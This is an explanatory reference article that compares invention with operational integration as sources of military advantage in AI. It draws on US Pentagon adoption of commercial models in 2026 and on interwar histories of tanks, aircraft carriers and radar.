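# Whether advantage in advanced AI comes from invention or from operational integration

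## What do invention and integration mean, and how can each give an advantage?

Armed forces can gain an advantage from a new technology by having it first or by being first to learn how to fight with it. Historians of the years between the world wars often argue that doctrine and organisation gave armies and navies a greater advantage than the invention of the tank, the aircraft carrier or radar. Whether the same is true of advanced AI is disputed.

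The aircraft carrier is the usual example. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Horowitz (2018) recounts that the British navy invented it in 1918 and at first wanted its aircraft to spot for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used the same type of ship as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare.

Invention means creating a new technical capability. In AI, this is the research and training that produce a stronger frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. Integration means changing doctrine, organisation, training, data and supply so that a capability works in real operations. Doctrine is an armed force's shared and taught account of how it will fight. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5120.02E* (2020) describes joint doctrine as fundamental principles that guide the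 use of forces and take judgment to apply. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across many users, units or countries. A technology can diffuse widely without being integrated. For example, every officer on a staff may have a chatbot while the staff plans exactly as before.

The word "innovation" can cause confusion because authors use it on both sides of the distinction between invention and integration. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "invention" for new AI methods, "innovation" for the products that companies build on them, and "adoption" for a decision to use such a product. Horowitz uses "military innovation" to mean a significant change in how a force organises itself and fights, which is close to integration. In 2018 he knew of no use of AI that met that standard.

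### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Before an AI model can have an effect in war, it must go through research, release, approval for secure networks, connection to data, user training and changes in doctrine. It can stall at any of these steps. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a convenient example because it went through the early steps in 2026, largely in public view.

Research stalls when it lacks chips, data, skilled people or a method that works. Horowitz said the price of computing power might shut out all but the wealthiest companies and countries. Once a model is finished, its developer may decide not to release it. Since an executive order of 2 June 2026, US developers can also submit their most advanced models for government review before public release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. This voluntary review gives developers time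 to fix flaws, but it could delay release.

ChatGPT lost time getting approval for use by the US military. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give commercial AI models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and officials said that ChatGPT and others would soon follow. In mid-June 2026 OpenAI still expected to join in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. ChatGPT launched on the portal on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026) describes in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* as months of security testing. By then it had cleared Impact Level 5, the authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

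That is nearly nine months from the portal's announcement, for a tool that helps with documents. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) had asked for arrangements with suppliers that would put the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the nine months were for bringing a new supplier onto the network, and the next version of ChatGPT may be approved more quickly.

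A dispute over contract terms can keep a model out of use even when it has no technical fault. Anthropic's Claude was also due on GenAI.mil. The company wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported, but Claude was still not on the portal. Classified networks need their own arrangements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements with eight AI companies, announced in May, to deploy their systems on those networks. Testing and connection come after such agreements.

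Next the model needs data. A user can draft a memo from the files to hand, but planning an operation takes current information about forces, supplies and targets, and much of that is disorganised or missing. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites the manager of an Army AI project who said in 2024 that its data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place", and a Navy official who said that the service captures only a tiny share of the data its warships generate. Offices that hold good data may also refuse to share it. Under the January strategy, any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's chief AI office has seven days to justify the refusal.

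People then have to learn to use the system. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), roughly half of those entitled to use it. This count measures access and doesn't distinguish someone who fills in travel forms with a model from someone who plans convoys with it. In November, the Pentagon was still making AI a "fundamental requirement" in the training of its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*).

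Changing doctrine is harder still, because people must give up ways of working they built their careers on. Horowitz argues that a new way of fighting spreads more slowly when it disrupts what a force sees as its main task, or the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The January strategy says that fitting AI into existing workflows will not be enough, and tells each service chief and combatant commander to name an officer responsible for developing AI tools and concepts of war together. In December 2026 an internal Pentagon memo also set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon can set up a headquarters fairly fast, but habits take longer to change. Steckler, a former Army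 aviation officer, observes that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

More is publicly known about the military's use of Claude than about its use of ChatGPT. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude in the 2026 war with Iran through Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If these figures are right, target processing no longer limited operations. Steckler judges that the faster strikes did not lead to strategic success.

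Integration can also be reversed, but this takes time. Claude was already in use on classified systems when the order to remove it came, around the end of February. As of September, officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Even a fast-tracked replacement was expected to take about seven months.

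### The fielded lead

A research lead is the time by which one side reaches a given model capability before its rival. Integration time runs from having a model to using it effectively across the force. Putting the two together gives what this reference calls the fielded lead:

fielded lead = research lead + rival's integration time − own integration time

Suppose country A trains a model six months before country B does, but A then needs 24 months to use it well and B needs only 15. B would be using its model well 21 months after A finished training, three months ahead of A.

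| | Has the model | Uses it effectively across the force |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | month 0 | month 24 |
| Country B | month 6 | month 21 |

A wins the research race but still fields the capability three months after its rival. To draw level, it could extend its research lead to nine months or cut its integration time to 21, since a month of either has the same effect in the formula. An integration time of 24 months is plausible. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler notes that it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. That timeline covered only delivery, not the time units would need to work out how to fight with the systems.

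The formula follows a single model, so it doesn't account for rivals skipping a generation. If B ignores the first model, gets a stronger one at month 12 and takes the same 15 months to integrate it, B is ready at month 27. By then A has used its older model for only three months and faces a better one. A can avoid this if it can swap the newer model into the system it has already built, since much of the work on data, networks and training carries over. The January strategy calls for modular designs for this reason. Integration therefore takes a long time for the first model and less for each replacement, and a force that has completed the first integration may keep the benefit for years.

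The formula also measures only time, not how much the capability is worth. Integrating a model quickly gives no advantage if the model is too weak for the task. Steckler puts technical problems first among his eight kinds of barrier for that reason. On small drones, AI models that can reason about a scene take far longer to reach a decision than combat allows. A two-year lead in fielding such a system would be worth almost nothing, and could even be harmful. Kuo (2022), in *Dangerous Changes*, argues that new ways of fighting can weaken a force, most often when its commitments exceed its resources and it cuts older capabilities to pay for new ones before it has clear evidence that the new ones work.

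### Advantage in what?

"Advantage" covers at least three things, and the balance between invention and integration may differ among them.

Battlefield advantage means winning fights, or winning them while losing or spending less. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use a standard definition of military effectiveness as the process by which armed forces turn resources into fighting power. On that definition, a model is a resource, and it gives its owner nothing in battle until armed forces turn it into fighting power. The fielded lead fits battlefield advantage best.

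Economic advantage means higher output and income, which in time also pay for armed forces. Firms do most of the integration, so a country whose military adopts AI slowly could still do well economically. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* treats military adoption and economic integration as separate races. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* makes the stronger claim that the economic gain goes to whoever first spreads AI across industries, and that building the first frontier model does not secure it. That seems a little too strong, because a company with the best model can sell access immediately and earn money from its invention before the wider economy has changed.

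Bargaining advantage means getting concessions without a fight, and it depends on what the other side believes. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, lists perception versus reality among the dilemmas of a race towards AI with general, human-like ability. A laboratory result might influence a negotiation before any military unit has used the model, or the rival might dismiss a capability that nobody has fielded. Governments rarely explain why they gave way, so evidence of either effect is hard to find.

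### Three positions

Some argue that advantage comes mainly from research. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that military predominance now derives from supremacy in AI models, because the Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on them. Research can have this effect because a better model can improve every system that runs on it at the same time, which no single new weapon does. Horowitz, who mostly stresses organisation, allows that being first would matter more if the key military uses came out of defence research that others find hard to copy, or if computing costs kept most countries out. The strongest version of the argument is that research could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

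Others argue that integration decides who has the advantage. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, treats the speed of moving AI from experiment to trusted use in the field as the deciding factor between the United States and China. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Aaron Estes, a security-company executive and former defence and intelligence official, says that once models are "good enough", a three-month lead can quickly disappear if the other side is better at putting AI to work. His view is based on experience rather than measurement, and it could fail if the lead grows beyond a few months or if the standard for "good enough" rises as both sides' models improve.

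A third view is that invention and integration limit each other. Elbaum grants that an operational edge requires integrating frontier models as well as having access to them. Goldman and Grossman (2026) call the rush to deploy AI "the wrong race" and want superiority in collecting data, building models and deploying them, all together. If they are right, the relation is closer to multiplication than to the addition in the fielded-lead formula, so a zero in any factor gives a zero overall. Which factor to fund next then depends on which is scarcer. Integration is scarcer between rivals whose models are months apart and whose forces need years to absorb them. Research would be scarcer if only one side had a model that could do an important military task at all.

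## What decided the interwar contests in tanks, carriers and radar?

The standard comparison of the period is *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), edited by the historians Williamson Murray and Allan Millett. It traces the same new weapons through several armed forces, which had closely resembled one another in 1914 but by 1939 had developed very different answers to the same problems. In *Two Lectures*, Murray (2002) said of the American services that education, experiment and leadership mattered most, and that "technology and resources were only enablers". Tanks, carriers and radar are the usual evidence for that view, though some support it better than others.

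### Tanks

Britain sent the first tanks into battle in September 1916, on the Somme. France followed in April 1917 and soon built better ones, according to Tank Archives' *Colossus on Clay Feet* (2021). Germany made only about twenty tanks of its own design before the war ended, and the Treaty of Versailles then forbade it to have any. The chapter *Armored warfare* (Murray and Millett, 2012) describes all these early tanks as slow, unreliable and fit only for crossing the ground between the trenches and breaking into the enemy's line. J. F. C. Fuller, a British staff officer, planned to send tanks against German headquarters in 1919, but the war ended first. Britain thus came out of the war with the invention, some combat experience and the boldest idea for using tanks.

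By May 1940 Germany had tanks again, though fewer than its enemies. The Allied figures below come from Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, as cited by the blog Chris Intel Corner (2013). Estimates for Germany are 2,493 (History Learning Site) and about 2,400 (World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*).

| Force | Tanks, May 1940 |
|---|---|
| France (north-eastern front) | 3,254 |
| Britain | 310 in France, 330 on the way |
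| Belgium | about 270 |
| Netherlands | 40 armoured vehicles |
| Germany | about 2,400 to 2,500 |

The French also had thicker armour and bigger guns. Their Char B carried 40 to 60 mm of armour, a 47 mm gun in the turret and a 75 mm gun in the hull. Germany's best tanks, the Panzer III and IV, had no more than 30 mm of armour, and according to History Learning Site there were only 627 of them. Many of the others were Panzer Is, which carried only two machine guns. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, concludes that Germany had fewer and worse tanks.

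French tanks led in armour and guns but trailed in the features that help a crew fight as part of a group. In most French tanks the commander sat alone in the turret, where he had to load, aim and fire the gun while also directing the driver and watching the battle. The turrets of the German Panzer III and IV had room for three men. Most French light tanks also lacked a radio. Tank Archives blames the French defeat on the tanks themselves, which goes too far when so many German tanks could not have damaged a Char B.

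Germany did much of its integration before it had any tanks. Hans von Seeckt, who rebuilt the army after 1919, set up 57 committees to study the war it had just lost. He asked them what new situations had arisen, how well pre-war ideas had worked in them, what the army had learned about the new weapons and which problems remained unsolved. His troops held their first exercise in motorised movement in 1922, four years before the British held one, by Murray's count. In later exercises they covered cars with plywood to stand in for tanks. Two senior generals turned the lessons into a new combat manual in the early 1930s, and the first panzer divisions followed in 1935.

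A panzer division combined tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers who had enough vehicles to keep up with them. Tanks could break through quickly but needed infantry and engineers to cross a river or clear a wood. Heavy artillery was too slow to follow a breakthrough, so dive-bombers took over part of its work. A commander near the front could redirect his tanks by radio within minutes. Many ordinary German tanks had only a receiver, but that was enough to take orders. Officers who knew the purpose of an attack could change the plan without asking permission, which mattered when an opening might last only an hour.

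*Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* (Jennings, 2024) identifies radios and dive-bombers as the two critical innovations, but also stresses supply. The German command gave the main armoured force three extra transport detachments carrying 4,800 tons, so that it could drive to the coast with few pauses for fuel and ammunition.

France had armoured divisions too, but it tied many of its tanks to infantry moving at walking pace. Its doctrine of "methodical battle" relied on artillery and on careful, centrally planned steps. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, required officers to get High Command approval for anything they published, which made it harder for them to question this doctrine. Britain had the most original tank theorists but never built an army around their ideas, and its armour was still struggling to work with infantry and artillery in the desert in 1942.

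In May 1940 one German army group advanced into Belgium and the Netherlands, which drew the best Allied divisions north. Most of the German armour went through the Ardennes forest to the river Meuse. On 13 May three panzer divisions under Heinz Guderian tried to cross around Sedan, after hours of bombing that did little damage but demoralised many French defenders. Infantry and engineers made the assault in boats. Only one of the six main crossings succeeded immediately, and the first tank regiment was not fully across until the next morning.

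In two fights in May 1940, the side that combined its arms better beat tanks that its opponent had sent forward with too little support. On 15 May, near Chagny, a single French rifle company with some cavalry and a few anti-tank guns threw back most of the tanks of the 1st Panzer Division, which had left their infantry behind. The tanks got through only when the German infantry threatened the French rear. At Arras on 21 May, German anti-tank shells bounced off the thick armour of British Matilda tanks, and Erwin Rommel's division stopped the attack only by turning field artillery and anti-aircraft guns on the tanks.

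Guderian's leading troops reached the Channel on 20 May, a week after the crossing, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June. According to a table on Chris Intel Corner, Germany lost 839 tanks in May and June, about a third of those it started with.

### The argument over blitzkrieg

Germany won with methods that had developed gradually since 1918. Older accounts credit the victory to *blitzkrieg*, or "lightning war", a revolutionary method designed around tanks and aircraft to avoid another war of attrition. 1914-1918-online's *Military Lessons of the First World War* quotes Murray's summary of this view, which he and many later historians reject. German officers seldom used the word, and mostly meant a short war by it. The panzer divisions made up less than a tenth of the German force, and most of the remaining soldiers walked. The High Command did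 not expect to defeat France in six weeks, and Hitler was so worried about a French counterattack that he tried to slow the advance on 17 May.

Frieser treats the plan as a desperate gamble by a country that expected to lose a long war. Lloyd Clark's *Blitzkrieg* (2016) builds on Frieser's work. According to HistoryNet's review, Clark argues that Germany won by bringing older military methods up to date, and that tanks and dive-bombers alone did not decide the campaign.

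Other historians blame French strategy. Don Alexander, quoted in Intersec (2024), attributes the German success on the Meuse to "an erroneous strategy" rather than outdated French tactics. Gamelin had sent his main mobile reserve towards the Netherlands, far from Sedan, where second-rate divisions held the river. On this view, Sedan was a poor test of the two doctrines. Gembloux, in Belgium, was a fairer test because good French troops met panzer divisions there on 14 and 15 May. French infantry and artillery held them off and withdrew only because the breakthrough on the Meuse had exposed their flank.

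Luck and French mistakes can be overemphasised. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* objects that a long run of accidents is unlikely to favour one side every time, and points out that Guderian had deliberately ordered radios for the tanks. This objection seems right about events after the Meuse crossing. Luck helped the Germans cross, but it doesn't explain how they turned a weak bridgehead into an encirclement within a week, which took radios, fuel carried with them and officers used to acting on their own. The campaign is therefore good evidence that integration mattered more than inventing the tank or having the strongest one. It is weaker evidence that integration decided the result, because the same German methods failed at Gembloux against a well-placed defender.

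### Aircraft carriers

Britain's early lead was larger in carriers than in tanks. In 1918 it completed HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a flat deck from bow to stern. By then British naval pilots had torpedoed ships from the air and bombed an airship base from the sea. Britain shared its knowledge, sending the Americans the design of its first purpose-built carrier in late 1917, according to *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997). British instructors also trained Japanese naval pilots in the early 1920s.

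By 1941 Japan had the best carrier equipment. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, credits Japan with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots than the United States. Britain's newest carriers had armoured decks that could withstand bombs, but they carried fewer aircraft, and their main torpedo bomber was still the Swordfish, a biplane.

Britain fell behind partly because it merged its army and navy air services into the Royal Air Force (RAF) in April 1918. The navy's experienced pilots moved to the new service, where an officer who wanted a career in flying had to please superiors who believed in strategic bombing, meaning attacks on the enemy's cities and industry. The navy still ran the ships, but the RAF controlled the supply of aircraft. Van Tol writes that the RAF consistently opposed larger carrier air groups because they would take aircraft away from its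 own plans. The navy had few officers who understood flying and had the rank to argue back. It regained full control of its aircraft only in 1939.

Being first also put Britain at a disadvantage. It had built four carriers before anyone knew what a carrier needed, and could not afford to replace them. The limits of these ships shaped its aircraft, which in turn shaped its ideas about what carriers could do. In van Tol's judgment, the navy was learning "the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". American officers had fewer old ships to work around. They were also lucky that the naval treaty of 1922 let the United States convert two unfinished battlecruisers into the very large carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

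The US Navy began working out how to fight with carriers before it had one in operation. Under Admiral William Sims, the Naval War College at Newport used war games to test how carriers would fight. Battleships fire a steady stream of shells and can shift it from one target to the next, but the games showed that a carrier strikes in pulses, because its aircraft arrive together and must then return to land, refuel and rearm. The force of a pulse grows with the number of aircraft in it, and a strong first pulse can wreck the enemy's carriers before they can strike back. In a game at the end of 1923, the side with five carriers launched 200 aircraft and damaged its opponent's carriers and one of its battleships. The players concluded that enemy carriers should be the first target.

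A carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could launch at once, and in the 1920s that number depended mostly on how fast it could land them again. British crews lowered each aircraft to the hangar before the next one landed, which took about five minutes, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2024). At that rate, twelve aircraft needed an hour to land. A larger strike would have left pilots circling until they ran out of fuel, even if the ship had room for their aircraft.

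Captain Joseph Reeves had supervised the Newport games before he took charge of the trials on USS *Langley*, the Navy's first carrier, in 1925. He had deckhands free each aircraft from the arresting cables and push it forward instead of sending it below, and a barrier of raised wires protected the parked aircraft from the next one to land. Naval Gazing (2025) describes how Reeves and his second-in-command gave every deckhand a single job and a coloured shirt to show it, a system that carriers still use. The pilots protested because a clear deck let them fly round again after a bad landing. They had to comply, whereas RAF pilots on a British carrier could complain to their own service.

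According to Murray, *Langley* went from 14 aircraft to 48 within a year. Naval Gazing gives a rise from about a dozen to about 40. On either count, the ship could launch more than three times as many aircraft without better engines or a larger deck. HMS *Courageous*, roughly twice *Langley's* size, carried up to 48. The big American carriers of the early 1930s also held far more aircraft than British ones, though Murray's figure of over five times as many can only be true of the smallest British carriers.

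The Navy then tested the idea at sea in its annual exercises, the Fleet Problems. In 1929 *Saratoga* left the main fleet and surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal. Three years later *Lexington* made a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor. Umpires and officers took the results back to Newport and used them to change the rules of the next games. But the Navy had not finished integrating the carrier when war came. Jones shows that official reports played down both mock attacks, and that in 1941 American doctrine still treated carriers as support for the battleships.

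In April 1941 Japan placed its carriers under one command, the First Air Fleet, and trained their squadrons to attack as a single force, while other navies still mostly used carriers one or two at a time. In December Japan sent about 350 aircraft from six carriers against Pearl Harbor and put the American battle line out of action.

Britain had integrated carriers only modestly, but that was enough for success against Italy, whose fleet had no carriers and whose harbour at Taranto had no radar. In November 1940, 21 Swordfish from a single carrier torpedoed three of Italy's six battleships at anchor there. Japan was a stronger opponent. Britain had introduced the carrier with *Argus* in 1918 and had helped train the Japanese navy, but by 1942 Japan had modern carrier aircraft and routinely massed them. That April, five Japanese carriers entered the Indian Ocean with well over 200 aircraft,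 against about 100 on the British side. They sank two heavy cruisers and the small carrier *Hermes*, while the British commander kept his two modern carriers out of reach by day.

Two months later, at Midway, the Americans sank four of those six Japanese carriers and lost one of their own. The work on *Langley* helped three American carriers bring about 230 aircraft, almost as many as four Japanese ones. But American codebreakers had also revealed the Japanese plan, and the American ships had radar while the Japanese carriers had none. Jones also points to bold decisions and luck, and describes poor coordination among the American squadrons. Better integration alone therefore doesn't explain the victory, and Japan had, if anything, been ahead in massing carriers.

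Japan could not keep that advantage. Its system depended on a small group of superb pilots, and its training schools could not replace them quickly. The United States had lost four carriers by the end of 1942, and Jones describes units still improvising their formations and fighter control. But the Americans wrote up their mistakes and changed their methods. Van Tol dates the mature carrier force, able to attack ships or land targets on its own, to 1944. By that reckoning, integration took about twenty years from the first Newport games, including two years of war.

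### Radar

No single country invented radar. A German engineer patented a way to detect ships by radio echo in 1904, and several countries were working on practical sets by the mid-1930s. In Britain, a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard directed air-defence research, and Robert Watson-Watt's team showed in February 1935 that a bomber reflected radio waves strongly enough to detect. Hugh Dowding, then head of RAF research, found money for the first experiments. German naval researchers had begun slightly earlier, but by 1939 neither Britain nor Germany had a significant research lead.

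| Set | Wavelength | Approximate range | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home (British) | 10–13 metres | 160 km or more | Fixed masts up to 110 metres tall |
| Freya (German) | 2.4 metres | 100 km | Rotating aerial, transportable |
| Würzburg (German, from 1940) | 53 centimetres | 30 km | Rotating dish, transportable |

Germany had more refined radar than Britain. Shorter wavelengths allow a smaller aerial and a narrower beam, so German operators could turn a Freya towards a target and read its direction well. The Würzburg was accurate enough to aim guns. Britain's Chain Home could not turn, detected almost nothing inland and often missed low-flying aircraft. Its main advantage was range. Watson-Watt chose old-fashioned wavelengths for it because industry could supply the parts at once. He reasoned that the second-best set would come too late and the best would never come. The balance of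 equipment shifted only after British physicists built the cavity magnetron in 1940.

Britain's greater strength was deciding what to do with radar information. Fighter Command was formed under Dowding in July 1936. That summer, pilots at Biggin Hill began practising interceptions with imitation radar reports before the real stations were ready, much as the Americans used games to learn how to use carriers they did not yet have. By the summer of 1940, a German raid set off the following steps.

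1. An operator at a coastal radar station saw an echo, measured its distance and estimated its direction, height and number of aircraft. She telephoned these figures to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, north-west of London.
2. Staff in the filter room compared reports from neighbouring stations. Each station measured distance much better than direction, so they drew an arc from each one and marked where the arcs crossed. They also removed duplicates and friendly aircraft, which left one track for each raid.
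3. Tellers passed that track by telephone to operations rooms at headquarters, at the regional groups and at the sectors within them. Everyone now saw the same picture. Plotters used counters in colours that changed every five minutes, so a glance at the table showed which information was old.
4. Once the raid crossed the coast, radar lost it. Volunteers of the Observer Corps took over with binoculars and telephones from about a thousand posts.
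5. The group commander chose which squadrons to send and which to hold back. The sector controller ordered them into the air and gave the leader a course and height by radio.
6. Direction-finding stations picked up an automatic signal from the fighters and fixed their position. The controller could then see both sides on his table and correct the course until the pilots saw the enemy.

The filter room kept raw reports from overwhelming the commanders. It let Dowding keep his fighters on the ground until a raid was coming, rather than wear out his pilots and engines on all-day patrols.

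Germany had no comparable system in 1940. Its air force and navy developed radar separately, and the air force planned to attack rather than defend. Even so, loosely coordinated radar and fighters could succeed against unescorted bombers. On 18 December 1939 a Freya radar station detected 22 British bombers far out over the North Sea. The warning reached the fighters slowly, but they still shot down twelve.

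In the Battle of Britain, German commanders knew about the radar masts but did not realise that the stations fed a larger air defence system. Murray thinks this is why they soon stopped attacking the stations after bombing several on 12 August 1940, when most were back on the air within hours. He dates a true German system to the months after the raids on Hamburg in July 1943, although German controllers had been guiding individual night fighters by radar since 1941. Between July and October 1940, Germany lost about 1,700 aircraft and Fighter Command lost 900 to 1,000. Germany never won control of the air over southern England.

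Radar was one of several reasons Britain won the Battle of Britain. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* points out that Germany's main fighter, the Bf 109, carried too little fuel for long fights over England. British ministers had also bought more fighters than the RAF asked for, against the wishes of officers who wanted bombers. Because the fighting was over Britain, German pilots who parachuted from damaged aircraft became prisoners, while British pilots landed at home.

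Invention also mattered more in this case than the usual account suggests. Britain already had most of the organisation in 1918, when observers, telephones and a central control room directed the defence of London. Murray notes that only radar was missing. By the 1930s, bombers had become too fast for such a system. Britain's best alternative to radar was a set of concrete mirrors that picked up engine noise from perhaps 30 km away. A bomber flying at 320 km an hour covers that distance in under six minutes, which was not long enough for fighters to take off and climb to meet it. Chain Home's 160 km range gave them half an hour. Without radar, Dowding's well-run system would have had too little time to act. Once both sides had radar, Britain's better use of it mattered more than Germany's better sets.

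### What Murray and Millett found

Comparing many such cases, Murray finds that forces did best when they prepared for a particular enemy. The US Navy planned against Japan, Fighter Command against the German air force, and the German army against France and Poland. British and American bomber forces planned against an unspecified opponent, and their ideas went badly wrong. The American case shows that a force can put great effort into integrating a weapon and still base that work on a mistaken idea. American airmen developed a detailed doctrine of precision bombing, taught it at their own school and assigned some of their best officers there. By 1940, Murray writes, the doctrine had become dogma, and the airmen ignored evidence from the air war over Britain that they needed to defeat enemy fighters first. In 1943 they twice sent unescorted bombers to Schweinfurt and lost 60 bombers each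 time.

In Murray's account, honest testing separated the successes from the failures. French officers took military education as seriously as German ones, but the High Command chose the lessons in advance and studied the battles that supported them. At Newport, students could look for flaws in an idea, and the fleet then tested it at sea. Murray also finds that successful changes came gradually, under leaders who stayed in their posts for years, and that new units made the old ones more effective instead of replacing them. The panzer divisions, for example, needed ordinary infantry to hold the Allies' attention in Belgium. He gives the most weight to each service's culture, though why those cultures differed is a separate dispute.

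These findings rely on hindsight. Murray concedes that historians start from a striking event such as Sedan or Midway and trace the decisions that led to it, which makes the result look more certain than it was. If a few German boat crossings had failed on 13 May 1940, historians might have praised French caution. The three cases also favour integration because nearly every major power could build tanks, carriers and radar by 1939, so possession alone could not set one power apart from another.

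Murray doubted that the interwar period was the best model for later ones. Officers of the 1920s had just fought a war in which almost every important new weapon had appeared, so they knew which questions to ask. Technology then changed fairly steadily, and most forces could guess whom they would fight. He thought the years from 1872 to 1914 resembled his own time more closely. Electricity, the telephone, the combustion engine and industrial chemistry changed armies and societies together, and little in the last big European war had shown how these technologies would change the next one. The armies of 1914 had held exercises for decades but still needed four years of fighting to learn how to use the technology they had.

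## Why did some armed forces integrate new weapons well and others badly?

Murray credits the interwar successes to honest testing, patient leaders and each service's culture. That leaves open why some services had these things while others, with similar weapons and enemies, did not. Political scientists have given four main answers, which differ most on who causes a service to change.

### Four explanations

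Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) starts from the idea that armed forces dislike change. Posen argues that officers prefer familiar, offensive plans, because an attacker faces less uncertainty than a defender who must react. Left alone, a service keeps refining what it already does. When ministers fear a foreign enemy, they look closely at their armed forces' plans and step in to change them if they dislike what they find. They lack the expertise to write doctrine themselves, so they rely on mavericks, officers with unusual ideas who will work with civilians against the wishes of their own service.

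Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, gives officers more credit. On his account, peacetime change begins when respected senior officers form a new theory of victory, which explains what the next war will look like and how to win it. They turn this theory into tasks that units can practise. Then they have to win a struggle over promotion, because ambitious young officers will avoid a speciality that never leads to high command.

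Rosen's example is Rear Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics. Naval aviators objected to him at first because his background was in battleships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014), they later saw that they needed someone who could fight for them inside the officer corps. Rosen counts 24 years from 1919, when the Navy's General Board first considered naval aviation, to 1943, when the Pacific Fleet published its carrier doctrine. New technology could arrive much faster, but junior officers needed most of a career to reach the top.

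Elizabeth Kier argues in *Imagining War* (1997) that officers' shared beliefs limit the options they can see. Politicians also set limits, often for domestic reasons. The French left feared that a professional army might threaten the republic, and in 1928 parliament cut conscription to one year. French officers were convinced that men with so little training could fight only a defensive, tightly controlled battle, so they wrote a doctrine for that kind of battle. Officers with other beliefs might have drawn a different conclusion from the same law.

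An armed service's culture is easier to describe after a war than before it. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla reviewed cultural explanations in *Predicting Military Innovation* (1999), a study for the US Army, but declined to use them because they thought such explanations predict little.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that once one country has shown that a new way of fighting works, its rivals' ability to adopt it depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money needed depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. A force can manage more change if it has more of what Horowitz calls organisational capital. Forces have more of it if they define their main task broadly, spend on experiments and are young enough that few groups inside them can block change. For example, a navy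 that defines its main task as winning battleship duels must change more to adopt the carrier than one that defines it as controlling the sea. When an innovation requires a lot of both money and organisational change, few countries adopt it and the leader keeps its advantage longer.

### Fighter Command as a test

Posen and Rosen both use British air defence as evidence but tell its history differently. The table lists each theory's predictions. The entries for Kier and Horowitz are inferences from their general arguments.

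| Theory | When air defence should improve | Who should drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Posen | From 1934, as Germany rearms | Ministers and a maverick, against the RAF's wishes |
| Rosen | Gradually, from the early 1920s | Senior RAF officers, with specialists rising behind them |
| Kier | As far as the RAF's belief in bombing allows | RAF officers, within limits set by domestic politics |
| Horowitz | Early, because Britain had money and a wartime organisation to build on | Any service that can pay for it and absorb it |

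The RAF's files support Rosen on timing. Alexander's article in the RAF's journal, *'Despised and Neglected'?*, describes the meetings of July 1923 at which the RAF planned its home force. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the RAF and a firm believer in bombing, compared air defence to a football team that only guards its goal. He proposed 39 bomber squadrons and 13 fighter squadrons. Four air vice-marshals, one of whom had been deputy commander of London's air defences in the war, asked for between 14 and 20 fighter squadrons, and Trenchard settled on 17.

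By 1928 a home-defence fighter was the RAF's top aircraft requirement. In the 1931 exercises, fighters intercepted 83 per cent of daylight raids and 46 per cent of night raids. Faster bombers later undid much of this progress, and exercises shortly before the Munich crisis of 1938 went badly. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with Posen's view that the RAF had done almost nothing useful before 1934.

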